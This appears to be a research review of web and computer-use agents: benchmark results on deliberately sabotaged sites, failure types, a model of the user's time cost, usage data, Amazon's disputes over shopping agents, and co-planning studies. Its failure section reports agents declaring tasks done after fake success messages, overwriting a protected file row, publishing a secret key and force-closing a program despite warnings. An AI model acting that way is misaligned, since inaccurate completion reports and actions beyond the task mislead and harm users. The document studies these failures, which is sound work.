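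The researchers made changes in four places:

- In the site's content, they planted decoys, wrong answers and phishing emails.
- In the data held on the server, they scrambled timestamps, hid labels and corrupted single fields.
- In the traffic between browser and server, they added delays, temporary errors and forged messages of success.
- In the page itself, they misaligned labels, covered parts of the page or made a button ignore a click.

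Every change had to resemble a real fault, leave a visible sign and allow a competent user to work around it. For instance, the museum's site might show "Booking confirmed" without saving the booking, and a careful buyer would find no order in their account.

A script then checks the site's data against a list of changes the agent had to make and a list of data it had to leave alone. If the task is to mark five invoice emails as read, an agent fails if it marks only four or if it marks all five plus an unrelated message.

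The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. The last column shows how often runs on a changed site had failed when the agent declared them finished.

| | Normal site | Changed site | Failed despite being declared finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 44.5 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2 | 42.6 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 35.1 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5 | 31.6 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3 | 28.1 | 58 |
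| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1 | 15.2 | 85 |
| People, first attempt | 76.4 | 66.4 | – |
| People, second attempt | 80.7 | 75.0 | – |

All six models received the page's structure as text. When the site changed, their success rates fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points, and each model failed at least 39.6% of the tasks it had passed on the normal site. The forged success messages did the most damage. They appeared in about one run in six, and the agents failed 70% of those runs, usually because they accepted the message and stopped.

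People attempted 140 tasks, four for each combination of website and difficulty level. An annotator tried each task without practice, then again as soon as the researchers had reset the site. On the second attempt, people passed 75.0% of the tasks on changed sites, compared with 44.5% for the strongest agent. The changes mainly slowed people down, raising the median time for a second attempt from about 32 to 40 seconds.

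That comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage. They had just practised the task, whereas the agents remembered nothing from one run to the next, and the agent's 44.5% covers all 519 tasks. But even on their first attempt people passed 66.4%, and the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points. The results for particular kinds of change are less reliable because the groups are small. For example, on tasks that called for patience, people did better with the fault than without it.

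Yin and colleagues chose faults that would cause trouble, so the 44.5% figure doesn't estimate how agents perform under ordinary conditions. They also tested models that newer ones had surpassed by September. These limitations are weaker reasons to discount the last column of the table. When a site is malfunctioning, an agent's claim that it has finished is weak evidence that it has.

Three of the models also attempted the tasks from screenshots alone, and passed between 5.6% and 15.8% of them on changed sites. The software around the models may partly explain these low scores, since GPT-5.4 did well from screenshots on the short tasks in ComponentBench but passed only about 10% of even the unmodified tasks here. *WebPageBench* (2026) describes a more targeted way to change a site, in which researchers swap a single control, such as a date picker, and leave the rest of the page alone.

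### How small errors add up

An agent can choose well at almost every step and still fail most long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any error makes the task fail, the agent completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$.

| Steps | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (the museum tickets) | 94% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
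| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 318 | 4% | 73% |

The last row uses the average number of steps that Claude Opus 4.7 took on OSWorld 2.0 when it performed one action at a time. It completed 13.9% of the tasks. Taken at face value, the formula implies that it was about 99.4% reliable at each step, even though it failed most of the tasks. Small improvements in that reliability can matter a lot on long tasks. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% barely changes the chance of completing the museum errand, but it turns a 100-step task from a likely failure into a likely success.

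The formula doesn't account for recovery. An agent that clicks Sunday by mistake can notice and click Saturday instead. If it repairs nine errors in ten, a 1% error rate per step does only as much harm as a 0.1% rate without repairs. Xue and colleagues saw Operator recheck the requirements and put back filters it had missed. But in *OSWorld 2.0*, every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair. Some errors also can't be repaired, such as buying the wrong non-refundable tickets.

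Errors also aren't independent, because an agent that misreads a page often repeats the mistake. Across 100 runs of 100 steps each, 100 errors scattered at random would spoil about 63 runs, but the same errors in bursts of 25 would spoil only four. The formula can therefore overestimate the share of runs that fail. It also overestimates the chance that a retry will succeed, since an agent that fails to understand the museum's calendar today will probably fail tomorrow as well.

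Finally, task length explains only part of the failure rate, because the rest depends on whether a task includes a step that agents are bad at. On OSWorld 2.0, success fell with length: GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But they still failed most of the shorter tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that only 11% of the tasks that were easy for people, judging by the time they took, were also easy for agents. Closing a pop-up that moves around the screen takes a person a second, but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots may be unable to do it.

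### Seven kinds of failure

Dong and colleagues sorted the 122 genuine failures in their audit by the earliest mistake that ruined the run. In 39.3% of them, the agent failed to check its work or to react to what the page showed. Another 35.2% were planning failures, including misread instructions. A further 13.9% came from carrying out a sensible plan badly, for example by clicking the wrong thing. The AI markers often disagreed about the cause, so these shares are rough.

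How agents fail also depends on whether they receive the page as text or as screenshots. In BreakingWeb, among agents that received text, 75% of classified failures came from stopping too early, with a required change still missing. Two of the three agents that worked from screenshots failed mostly by getting stuck repeating an action.

In the cases below, the agents worked with no user present or with a simulated one. Websites can be designed to cause similar failures through prompt injection or dark patterns, which are interface features that steer users into choices against their interest.

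**Misclicks.** On a travel site in *OSWorld 2.0*, an advertisement kept drifting across the page. The agent aimed correctly at the ad's close button, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

An agent can miss content further down a page, such as a donation box, and it can also miss information that arrives elsewhere after it has started work. In OSWorld 2.0, one agent was processing purchase orders when a message in the team's chat overrode one of the rules. A later message changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. The agent kept following the old rules.

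**Missing details.** When a detail is missing, an agent may guess it or carry on without it. One OSWorld 2.0 task was to apply for a DS-2019, a form that exchange visitors to the United States need. The financial evidence was incomplete, and the agent could ask a simulated user for the rest. In the weaker runs, it submitted the incomplete application. OpenAI claims that Astra is better at asking when the answer could change the outcome.

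**Loops.** Repeated actions with no effect were the largest single category in the audit by Dong and colleagues, at 29.5% of genuine failures. One agent using a business system clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Loops should be among the easiest failures to detect, since a simple program can look for the same action followed by the same screen, though it would need to allow for pages that are slow to load.

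**Ignored constraints.** Mistakes with filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's errors on Online-Mind2Web. It often overlooked a price or date range or applied the wrong one. These errors are easy to miss in the final result because a list of search results with the wrong price filter looks much like a correct one. GPT-5.5 made a more serious mistake in the purchase-order task. Asked to add the approved purchases to a workbook, it edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row.

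**False reports of success.** In BreakingWeb, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. It submitted the return, received a fake success message and declared the task finished at the fifth step, without opening the order to check whether its status had changed. It passed the same task on the normal site. No evidence suggests that the agent intended to deceive, but a user who relied on its report would have believed that a refund was on the way.

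**Unwanted side effects.** An agent can complete its task and still do damage along the way. In OSWorld 2.0, one agent uploaded a software project as instructed, but this published a secret access key that was in one of the files. Another noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk. Agents also forced their way past obstacles. When LibreOffice showed an unexpected prompt, one agent repeatedly shut the program down and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

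A benchmark that checks only whether the task is done gives full marks to runs like the first of these. OpenAI therefore runs a separate internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it ran the models without some of the protections its products normally add.

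## When does an agent save its user time?

An agent saves its user time only if describing the task, answering approval requests, checking the result and fixing any failures take less time than doing the task by hand. Even an agent that succeeds most of the time can take up more of its user's time than it saves. If the user doesn't notice a failure, they have to bear its consequences.

### A simple model of the user's time

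Suppose an agent completes a task with probability $p$, and the user notices a failure with probability $d$. The user's expected cost in minutes is

$$C = s + a + c + (1-p)\,d\,r + (1-p)(1-d)\,\ell$$

Here $s$ is the time needed to specify the task, $a$ the time spent on approval requests and $c$ the time spent checking the result. A failure that the user notices takes $r$ minutes to repair. The loss from a failure they miss is $\ell$, which includes harm such as wasted money, converted into minutes.

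The numbers in this example are invented. A task takes 10 minutes by hand. Specifying it for an agent takes 1 minute, three approvals take 15 seconds each, and checking the result takes 2 minutes. The user notices 65% of failures. Repairing one takes 10 minutes, and an unnoticed failure is equivalent to losing 20 minutes.

| Minutes of the user's time | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 1.00 | 1.00 |
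| Approvals | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Checking | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Repairing failures the user notices | 1.30 | 3.25 |
| Loss from failures the user misses | 1.40 | 3.50 |
| **Expected cost** | **6.45** | **10.50** |
| **Saved, compared with 10 minutes by hand** | **3.55** | **−0.50** |

With these numbers, the agent breaks even at a success rate of about 54%. A perfect agent would save only 6.25 of the 10 minutes, because the user spends 3.75 minutes on the agent whether or not it succeeds.

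Those fixed 3.75 minutes make very short tasks a poor choice for delegation. The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, so a user with these overheads would lose time even with an agent that never failed. If a task takes an hour by hand, and the repair and the loss are six times as large as before, the agent saves about 40 minutes at $p = 0.8$ and breaks even at a success rate of 31%. The real advantage is smaller, because agents succeed less often on long tasks and the results usually take longer to check.

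Repetition also helps, because someone who gives the agent the same errand every week can reuse the instructions and, after a few weeks, has some idea of how reliable it is. Results that are quick to check help too. If the check took 30 seconds and caught 95% of failures, the user's expected time at $p = 0.8$ would fall from 6.45 minutes to 4.35. A ticket confirmation is quick to check, but verifying a comparison of twenty laptops would mean reopening most of the product pages.

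Checking isn't always worth the time. In the example with $p = 0.8$, a user who skipped the check and noticed no failures would expect to spend 5.75 minutes, which is less than the 6.45 with the check. The two minutes buy a 13% chance of turning a 20-minute loss into a 10-minute repair, and that is worth only 1.3 minutes. If a missed failure cost the equivalent of an hour, the same check would be worth 6.5 minutes. In general, a check pays for itself when

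$$(1-p)\,d\,(\ell - r) > c$$

As $p$ rises, the left side shrinks, so users can reasonably check less as agents improve. But they are then more likely to miss the failures that remain, which matters most where the loss is large.

Approvals enter the formula only as time the user spends. They can make up for their 45 seconds by preventing failures, which raises $p$, or by stopping the most harmful ones, which lowers $\ell$.

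### Speed and price

The model counts only the minutes the user spends on the task, so it includes the agent's whole running time if the user watches it work. If the user does something else in the meantime, the agent's speed hardly matters.

Watching an agent do a task in 2025 could take far longer than doing the task oneself. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two leading open-source agents on 39 OSWorld tasks. In one example, an agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which should take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds. Calls to large models, mainly to plan the next action and judge earlier ones, took up 76% to 96% of the running time. Steps also got slower as a task went on, because the agents sent the model the history of all earlier steps each time. One of the two agents cost $2.43 per task on average. While trying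 to make Bing the default search engine, it kept clicking in the wrong place for 18 steps, which cost $8.47 and took 27 minutes.

Abhyankar and colleagues also worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each OSWorld task. They report that the leading agents of the time took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, but this probably overstates the extra steps in successful runs. The figures come from dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by its two efficiency scores, 15.6% and 9.6%. Those scores fall when a successful run takes extra steps, and also when the agent spends many steps on tasks it never completes.

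Agents are much faster now. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran dozens of combinations of model and settings on identical virtual machines, and timed each task from the instruction until the agent stopped. On a selection of OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort scored 90.8% and took 90 seconds per task. On OSWorld 2.0, whose median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, Astra at high effort scored 75.0% and took about 15 minutes. The scores give partial credit, so the agent may have left many of those tasks unfinished. The comparison with people is also rough, because the study used only 52 of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Still, the size of the gap suggests that waiting is no longer the main obstacle on long tasks. On short tasks, the user's own overhead of 3.75 minutes can be longer than the 90 seconds the agent runs.

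Faster components don't always make a faster agent. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per OSWorld task at its low reasoning setting but only 268 at medium, because with less reasoning it repeated actions that didn't work. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot to a few milliseconds, Astra's time per task rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds. The screenshots sometimes arrived before a menu or dialog had opened, so the agent had to look again.

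Letting the agent carry out several actions from one model response saved time. At its highest setting, Astra took 127 seconds per task this way and 183 seconds when limited to one action per response, with the same score. In watch mode, however, several clicks can follow one another before the user has time to react.

Prices vary more than speeds. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Astra's best OSWorld score in about the same time, at $0.11 per task instead of $0.71. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra at high effort cost $7.39 per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort cost $2.91 and scored 59.9%. If a user's time is worth $30 an hour (another invented number), $0.71 equals less than a minute and a half of it, and $7.39 equals about 15 minutes. The $72 that Claude Opus 4.8 cost per OSWorld 2.0 task in June equals about 2.4 hours, more than most of the tasks would take by hand.

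A low price per task can also be misleading. In the June tests in *OSWorld 2.0*, the open-weight model MiniMax M3 cost about $2.40 per task and completed 4.6% of them, or roughly $52 per completed task, compared with about $350 for Opus 4.8. MiniMax was cheaper by this measure, but its user would have had to deal with about 95 failures in every 100 tasks.

Developers pay these prices for each use of a model. Consumers usually pay by subscription, such as the $20 or $200 a month that Perplexity charged in 2025, so an extra errand costs them nothing until they reach a usage limit.

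### What people use agents for

The largest study of browser agents in use is *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), which analysed records from Perplexity's browser Comet. The records run from July to October 2025 and cover millions of users and hundreds of millions of requests. Most of the researchers worked for Perplexity. They classified all the agent requests of 100,000 randomly chosen agent users to find out what people wanted.

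Productivity accounted for 36% of requests, learning and research for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Summarising research, editing documents, and searching for products or research information followed, at 6% or 7% each. Apart from the exercises, these tasks produce information or drafts, so failures are relatively minor. This pattern fits the cost model, but it has other possible explanations. For example, Perplexity opened Comet to university students a month before opening it to everyone, which probably increased the share of coursework.

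Shopping requests also included many tasks other than purchases, such as comparing products and looking for discounts. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* reports that in September 2026 people still rarely bought through agents, and mainly used them for research before choosing for themselves.

Interest in agents has grown since the Comet study. Meta's Muse was the top free app in Apple's US store a week after its launch, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. But downloads don't show how many people keep using an agent, and the evidence on that is thin. In the Comet data, people who joined on the first day made nine times as many agent requests as those who joined when the browser opened to everyone. The early users were probably more enthusiastic, but they may also have made more requests because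 they'd had the browser for 15 weeks instead of three. Users tended to stick with one kind of task in the short term, but over time requests moved from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers.

People may give up on an agent because it doesn't work the way they expect. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) had 31 people try two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, on the kinds of task that companies advertise. The participants were generally impressed but had serious difficulties. The agents' abilities often didn't match what participants expected, and the agents couldn't recognize their own limits well enough to work effectively with people. Users spend more time specifying tasks because of such mismatches, and may discover them only after the agent has failed.

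Yang's *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* summarises a more recent study, which covers the use of Perplexity's Computer from February to May 2026. Computer is an agent that uses many kinds of tools, not only a browser. It paused for the user in 38% of sessions. It asked for approval in 24% and asked an open question in 17%. Users stopped it in 3.7% of sessions, compared with 3.4% for Perplexity's ordinary search assistant, although Computer ran for much longer. Yang concludes that users largely trusted it to finish. They may also have been doing something else and missed actions they would have wanted to stop.

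The study estimates that Computer cut the time a task took by 87%, compared with using the search assistant and doing the remaining work by hand. The researchers assumed how long a person would need for each kind of manual action, rather than timing anyone, and allowed ten minutes for overseeing the agent. In Yang's summary, the agent saves time until oversight takes about four hours, or 24 times that allowance. The average task must therefore have taken very long by hand, so the 87% figure is a poor guide to how much time an agent saves on a short task.

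Yang's account resembles the model above. With an agent, each extra step takes the user little time, but specifying the task and verifying the result take a fixed amount. By the study's estimate, the search assistant took less of the user's time than the agent only if the user could do the manual steps in less than 20 minutes.

### Websites that keep agents out

An agent can be skilled enough for a task and still fail because the website blocks it. Benchmarks mostly leave this problem out. *OSWorld 2.0* uses custom-built versions of websites, partly to avoid the blocks that live sites use against bots, so its success rates don't reflect failures of this kind.

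Logins are the most common obstacle. The agent has to stop until the user takes over, unless its browser is already signed in or it has access to stored credentials. A CAPTCHA can also interrupt an agent, even one working for a legitimate customer. Either interruption is brief if the user is at the screen, but a user who has left for the afternoon may return to find the agent still waiting and the tickets they wanted sold out.

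Some sites deliberately refuse agents. A site can list unwelcome programs in a public file called robots.txt. According to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*, Amazon used its file to exclude two of OpenAI's programs: one that fetches live information to answer ChatGPT users' questions and one that indexes pages for search. The file isn't legally binding, and a program can ignore it.

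Robots.txt is also poorly suited to agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, points out that the file was designed for crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically. A browser agent acts for one person on a site whose owner may have no relationship with the agent's developer, and the owner and developer have no standard way to agree on terms. Perplexity has argued that its assistant needn't follow robots.txt when it fetches a page for a user, because it is doing just what a human assistant would do.

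A site can enforce a ban on agents only if it can recognise them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested agents from Gemini, Claude and Perplexity on an online survey in February 2026. The agents did not consistently identify themselves, but their input patterns were distinctive, which gives a site another way to detect them. Some refused to take the survey on ethical grounds, while Perplexity's agent completed it in seven of 30 attempts.

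An obvious block is one of the less harmful failures for the user. In the invented example, they lose the minute they spent specifying the task and then do it themselves in 10 minutes. They lose more if the agent responds to the block by buying from a more expensive shop and they don't notice.

### Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta

Amazon has gone furthest in trying to keep agents out. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon asked Perplexity in 2024 to stop using shopping agents on its site, and Perplexity agreed but later started again with Comet. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon also alleged that Perplexity had disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

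Amazon says an agent should identify itself and respect a shop's decision not to deal with it. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that Amazon compares agents to delivery and travel intermediaries, which identify themselves to the businesses they deal with. Amazon also says that Comet creates security risks and makes shopping and customer service worse.

Perplexity replies that an agent has the same permissions as its user, who is entitled to enter their own account. It also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising revenue, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the ads. Even if that may be part of Amazon's motive, the security concerns could still be valid. And a customer who is allowed to use their account isn't obviously allowed by the shop to send software there.

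In March 2026, a federal judge found strong evidence for Amazon's claim and temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from the site. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order on 4 August, in the first federal appeals court ruling on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

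The decision depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed them without authorisation. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the site, because Comet needs a user's direction to shop on Amazon. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

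Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision settled only the temporary ban. Amazon can still pursue its lawsuit in the San Francisco federal court where it began, and Digital Trends notes that claims based on Amazon's terms of service remain possible. Such claims could be awkward for customers, because if they are the ones accessing Amazon when they send an agent, they may also be the ones breaking its terms.

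The ruling also did not require Amazon to let agents in. Ten days later, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had blocked Muse after asking Meta to exclude the site. Muse users who tried to shop there saw a warning that continued access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*.

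Amazon complains that Meta never asked for permission, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Muse can open account pages and order histories when a user tells it to. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them, because they stay in secure storage. It also says a separate monitoring agent, Sentinel, approves whatever Muse sends online. These measures address the security complaint but not the demand that Muse identify itself. Amazon says its own tool for buying from other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

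In September, Amazon said it was in direct talks with Meta and declined to comment on possible legal action. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may not protect Meta, because Muse runs on Meta's cloud computers, while Comet is a browser on the user's own machine. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents.

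## Does agreeing on a plan first help?

Agreeing on a plan first seems to help most when the user knows something the agent needs but left it out of the request. The evidence for a wider benefit is weak. In the largest experiment so far, people who edited an agent's plans fixed a few bad ones but made some good ones worse. Planning also takes up the user's time before the agent has done anything, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents a failure or saves more time later.

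### From a request to an accepted plan

In Magentic-UI, the lead agent first judges whether the request is clear. If it isn't, the agent asks a question, such as which museum the user means. It then drafts a plan. The user can edit the plan before accepting it, or ask for a new one.

On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had only two steps. For the museum, a first draft of that length might be:

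1. Search the web for Saturday tickets to the city museum.
2. Buy two tickets.

The user might turn it into this:

1. Find Saturday's entry times on the museum's own website. Don't use resellers.
2. Show me the times and exhibitions, and let me choose.
3. Buy two standard tickets without a donation.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) also gives the example of editing the plan to prefer museums' official sites. This edit takes a few seconds, whereas a user who discovers after the purchase that the agent used a reseller already has tickets they can't return.

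Mozannar and colleagues expect four benefits from co-planning, which they present as hypotheses. Researchers have tested some of them much more than others.

| Expected benefit | In the museum errand | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing up an ambiguous request | The agent asks which museum the user means | Several, mostly without real users |
| Using what the user knows | The user knows which site is official | One simulation, which also included help during the task |
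| Using the user's skill at planning | The user notices a missing step | One large experiment, with mixed results |
| Making later monitoring easier | The user follows progress against three agreed steps | No direct test |

The simulation used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, with a language model playing the user. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each task. But this user could also help when the agent got stuck, and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent gave none. The result shows that a well-informed partner helps, but not how much of the gain came from planning.

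### Plans that people can read

Mozannar and colleagues designed Magentic-UI to write its plans as lists of sentences instead of computer programs, because most users would find a program hard to check. This gave up some flexibility, since a program can express branches ("if the morning is sold out, try the afternoon") and loops ("check every hour for returned tickets").

A user can still type "if the morning is sold out, try the afternoon" into a step. The system treats the whole sentence as one step, and the user depends on the agent to interpret it correctly. Some participants in a study of Magentic-UI complained about steps that combined several ideas.

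A short plan also leaves many decisions to the agent. Within a step, the web agent can change its approach without consulting the user, and Mozannar and colleagues often saw it do more than the step described. Someone who accepts "Buy two standard tickets" hasn't agreed to create a museum account, but the agent may create one while buying them. Listing every click would solve this problem, but few people would read the list.

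### Questions before the start

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, even when an assistant could reasonably read the request in several ways. In *AmbiBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, one agent that couldn't ask questions completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Another agent was weaker at carrying out tasks but could ask questions. It scored 26.2% on incomplete instructions and outperformed stronger agents on unclear tasks.

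How much it helps to answer an agent's question depends on what information is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates, without new runs, how results would change if agents received the information they asked for. Success would rise by 15.3 percentage points when the goal was unclear and by 8.1 points when the context was unclear. When a constraint was unclear, completion would rise by only 1.2 points and compliance by 4.5. These estimates suggest that users should state constraints, such as not wanting to pay for a donation, in the request rather than wait for the agent to ask.

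Waiting for the agent to ask is risky. The phone agents in *iPrefBench* (2026) obtained at most 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply, and between 23% and 40% of their questions were unnecessary. Success rates can hide this problem. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined successful runs on tasks where the agent might have needed to ask which item the user meant. In 55 of 64 such runs by three models, the agent chose the right item by chance while at least two plausible ones remained. A user who sees only the correct result cannot tell that the agent guessed.

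Developers can train agents to ask more often. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly judged whether it needed to ask about 84% of the time across vague and clear instructions. However, *Asking What Matters* (2026), which deals with software tasks, warns that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the outcome.

Most of this research uses simulated users, but Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested planning with 24 people, who each built spreadsheets with and without a "Plan Mode". In Plan Mode, the agent asks questions and then proposes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. If a user skips a question whose answer matters, the agent makes an assumption and states it in the plan.

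The finished spreadsheets were about equally good with and without Plan Mode, but participants did less refining with it and rated the experience more highly. Planning seems to have led them to explain more of what they wanted before the first draft rather than after it. That is a modest gain for a spreadsheet, which is easy to revise. It could matter more for a task that ends in a payment, though the study didn't test one. The researchers work for Microsoft, which has since added Plan Mode to Excel.

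### When people edit the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest test of co-planning. The researchers analysed results from 248 people recruited online, each of whom worked through six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent acted through commands in a simulation, so no money changed hands. Only half of the participants could edit the agent's plan before it started. Within each half, only some could correct the agent's actions as it worked.

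The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's initial plan was good and three for which it was flawed. In the currency task, for example, the flawed plan put two required transactions into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one of the transactions.

The table covers the two groups that let the agent run without correcting its actions. The trust figures come from the group that couldn't edit the plan.

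| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, plan not editable | Correct result, plan editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | Good | 94% | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 3% |

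Editing the plans significantly improved results on the currency task and significantly worsened them on the alarm task. The other differences could be due to chance. Across all six tasks and all four groups, editing had no clear effect on whether the agent got the right result. It slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, mainly because people changed plans that were already good.

Trust hardly varied by plan. About four in five participants or more trusted each plan, including one that never worked. He and colleagues expected people who edited a plan to judge it more critically. They counted a judgment as right if a participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. About 50% of judgments were right, whether or not participants could edit the plans. Someone who trusted all six initial plans without reading them would also have scored 50%.

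One weakness of this measure is that participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, but the researchers scored their answers against the quality of the plan. The credit card plan counted as flawed even though it usually worked, and the Japan plan counted as good even though the agent nearly always chose the wrong itinerary. Scoring against outcomes would make trust in the credit card plan look reasonable and trust in the Japan plan look badly misplaced. The main finding would still hold, because people trusted plans that worked and plans that failed at similar rates.

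People who could edit plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and felt less confident in the plans. Their lower confidence might have been useful if it had been specific to the flawed plans.

Co-planning may still be useful for tasks like the museum errand, despite the study's results. Participants worked on someone else's request, so they had no preferences of their own to add and probably little special knowledge. They mostly corrected the structure of plans, under strict formatting rules, for a model that was already old. Even when a plan was rated perfect, the agent got the wrong result about a third of the time.

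In the study of Magentic-UI, by contrast, seven of the 12 participants edited plans, mostly to add preferences. They generally found this easy, but the study didn't measure whether the edits improved the results. Three participants were disappointed that the system hadn't taken up their changes.

### Saving a plan for next time

Planning takes less effort per task if the user can reuse the plan. After Magentic-UI finishes a task, the user can have it save a plan for later. A language model writes a new list of steps from the full record of the run, including the user's messages, so the plan can include corrections the user made halfway through. The user can inspect and edit the saved plan in a gallery.

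Someone who visits the museum every month can run the saved plan again unchanged. For a different museum, they can attach it to a new request as a guide, and the system suggests relevant plans as they type. If users turn on automatic retrieval, the system describes the new task in general terms, looks for saved plans on similar topics, and has a language model discard irrelevant ones. At most one plan remains. If one does, the lead agent uses it as a hint when drafting the new plan.

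Saving a plan also saves its mistakes. Suppose the agent bought from a reseller and the user didn't notice the extra fee. The saved plan may include the reseller, and automatic retrieval could reuse that step for other museums. The user still sees each new plan before accepting it, but may read it less carefully because the last visit went well. A plan can also go out of date, for instance if the museum stops selling tickets at the door.

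Mozannar and colleagues did not study saved plans with users. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants review a finished run before adapting its workflow to a related task. That order at least gives them a chance to remove a bad step before repeating it.

### Choices that appear only on the page

A user can't plan for options they don't know about. They may want the cheapest tickets until they see that the special exhibition closes on Sunday. *AcCoRD* (2026) calls this a triggered preference, meaning one that forms only when the agent shows the user relevant information, so asking about it beforehand wouldn't help. Magentic-UI can search the web while it drafts a plan, which may turn up some of the options before the user accepts the plan.

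Ten of the 12 people in the Magentic-UI study changed part of the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who seem to describe the same sessions, report that some people changed course even after receiving a final answer.

Tests with simulated users often miss changes in what people want during a task. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated user has fixed preferences, while real people may form theirs as they see the options. *DynaRev* (2026) builds such changes into a benchmark for web agents. In one example, whether the user still wants to avoid overnight flights depends on the prices the search finds.

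One remedy is to let people revise the plan as results come in. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor in which a researcher and an agent share a plan for tasks such as finding papers. The researcher assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. They can run the steps one at a time, correct the agent's output and change later steps.

Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants edited about a third of the steps, often because an earlier result had given them a new idea. The chat had no shared plan, so the comparison can't show whether the benefit came from having a plan, assigning the steps or being able to revise them.

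In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly because they were short of time or curious about what it could do. When seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions and close reading.

The edited museum plan uses the same idea in its second step, where the agent shows the times and exhibitions and the user chooses. The plan only has to specify where the user will need to decide, not what they will want. But the user has to be available when the agent reaches that step.

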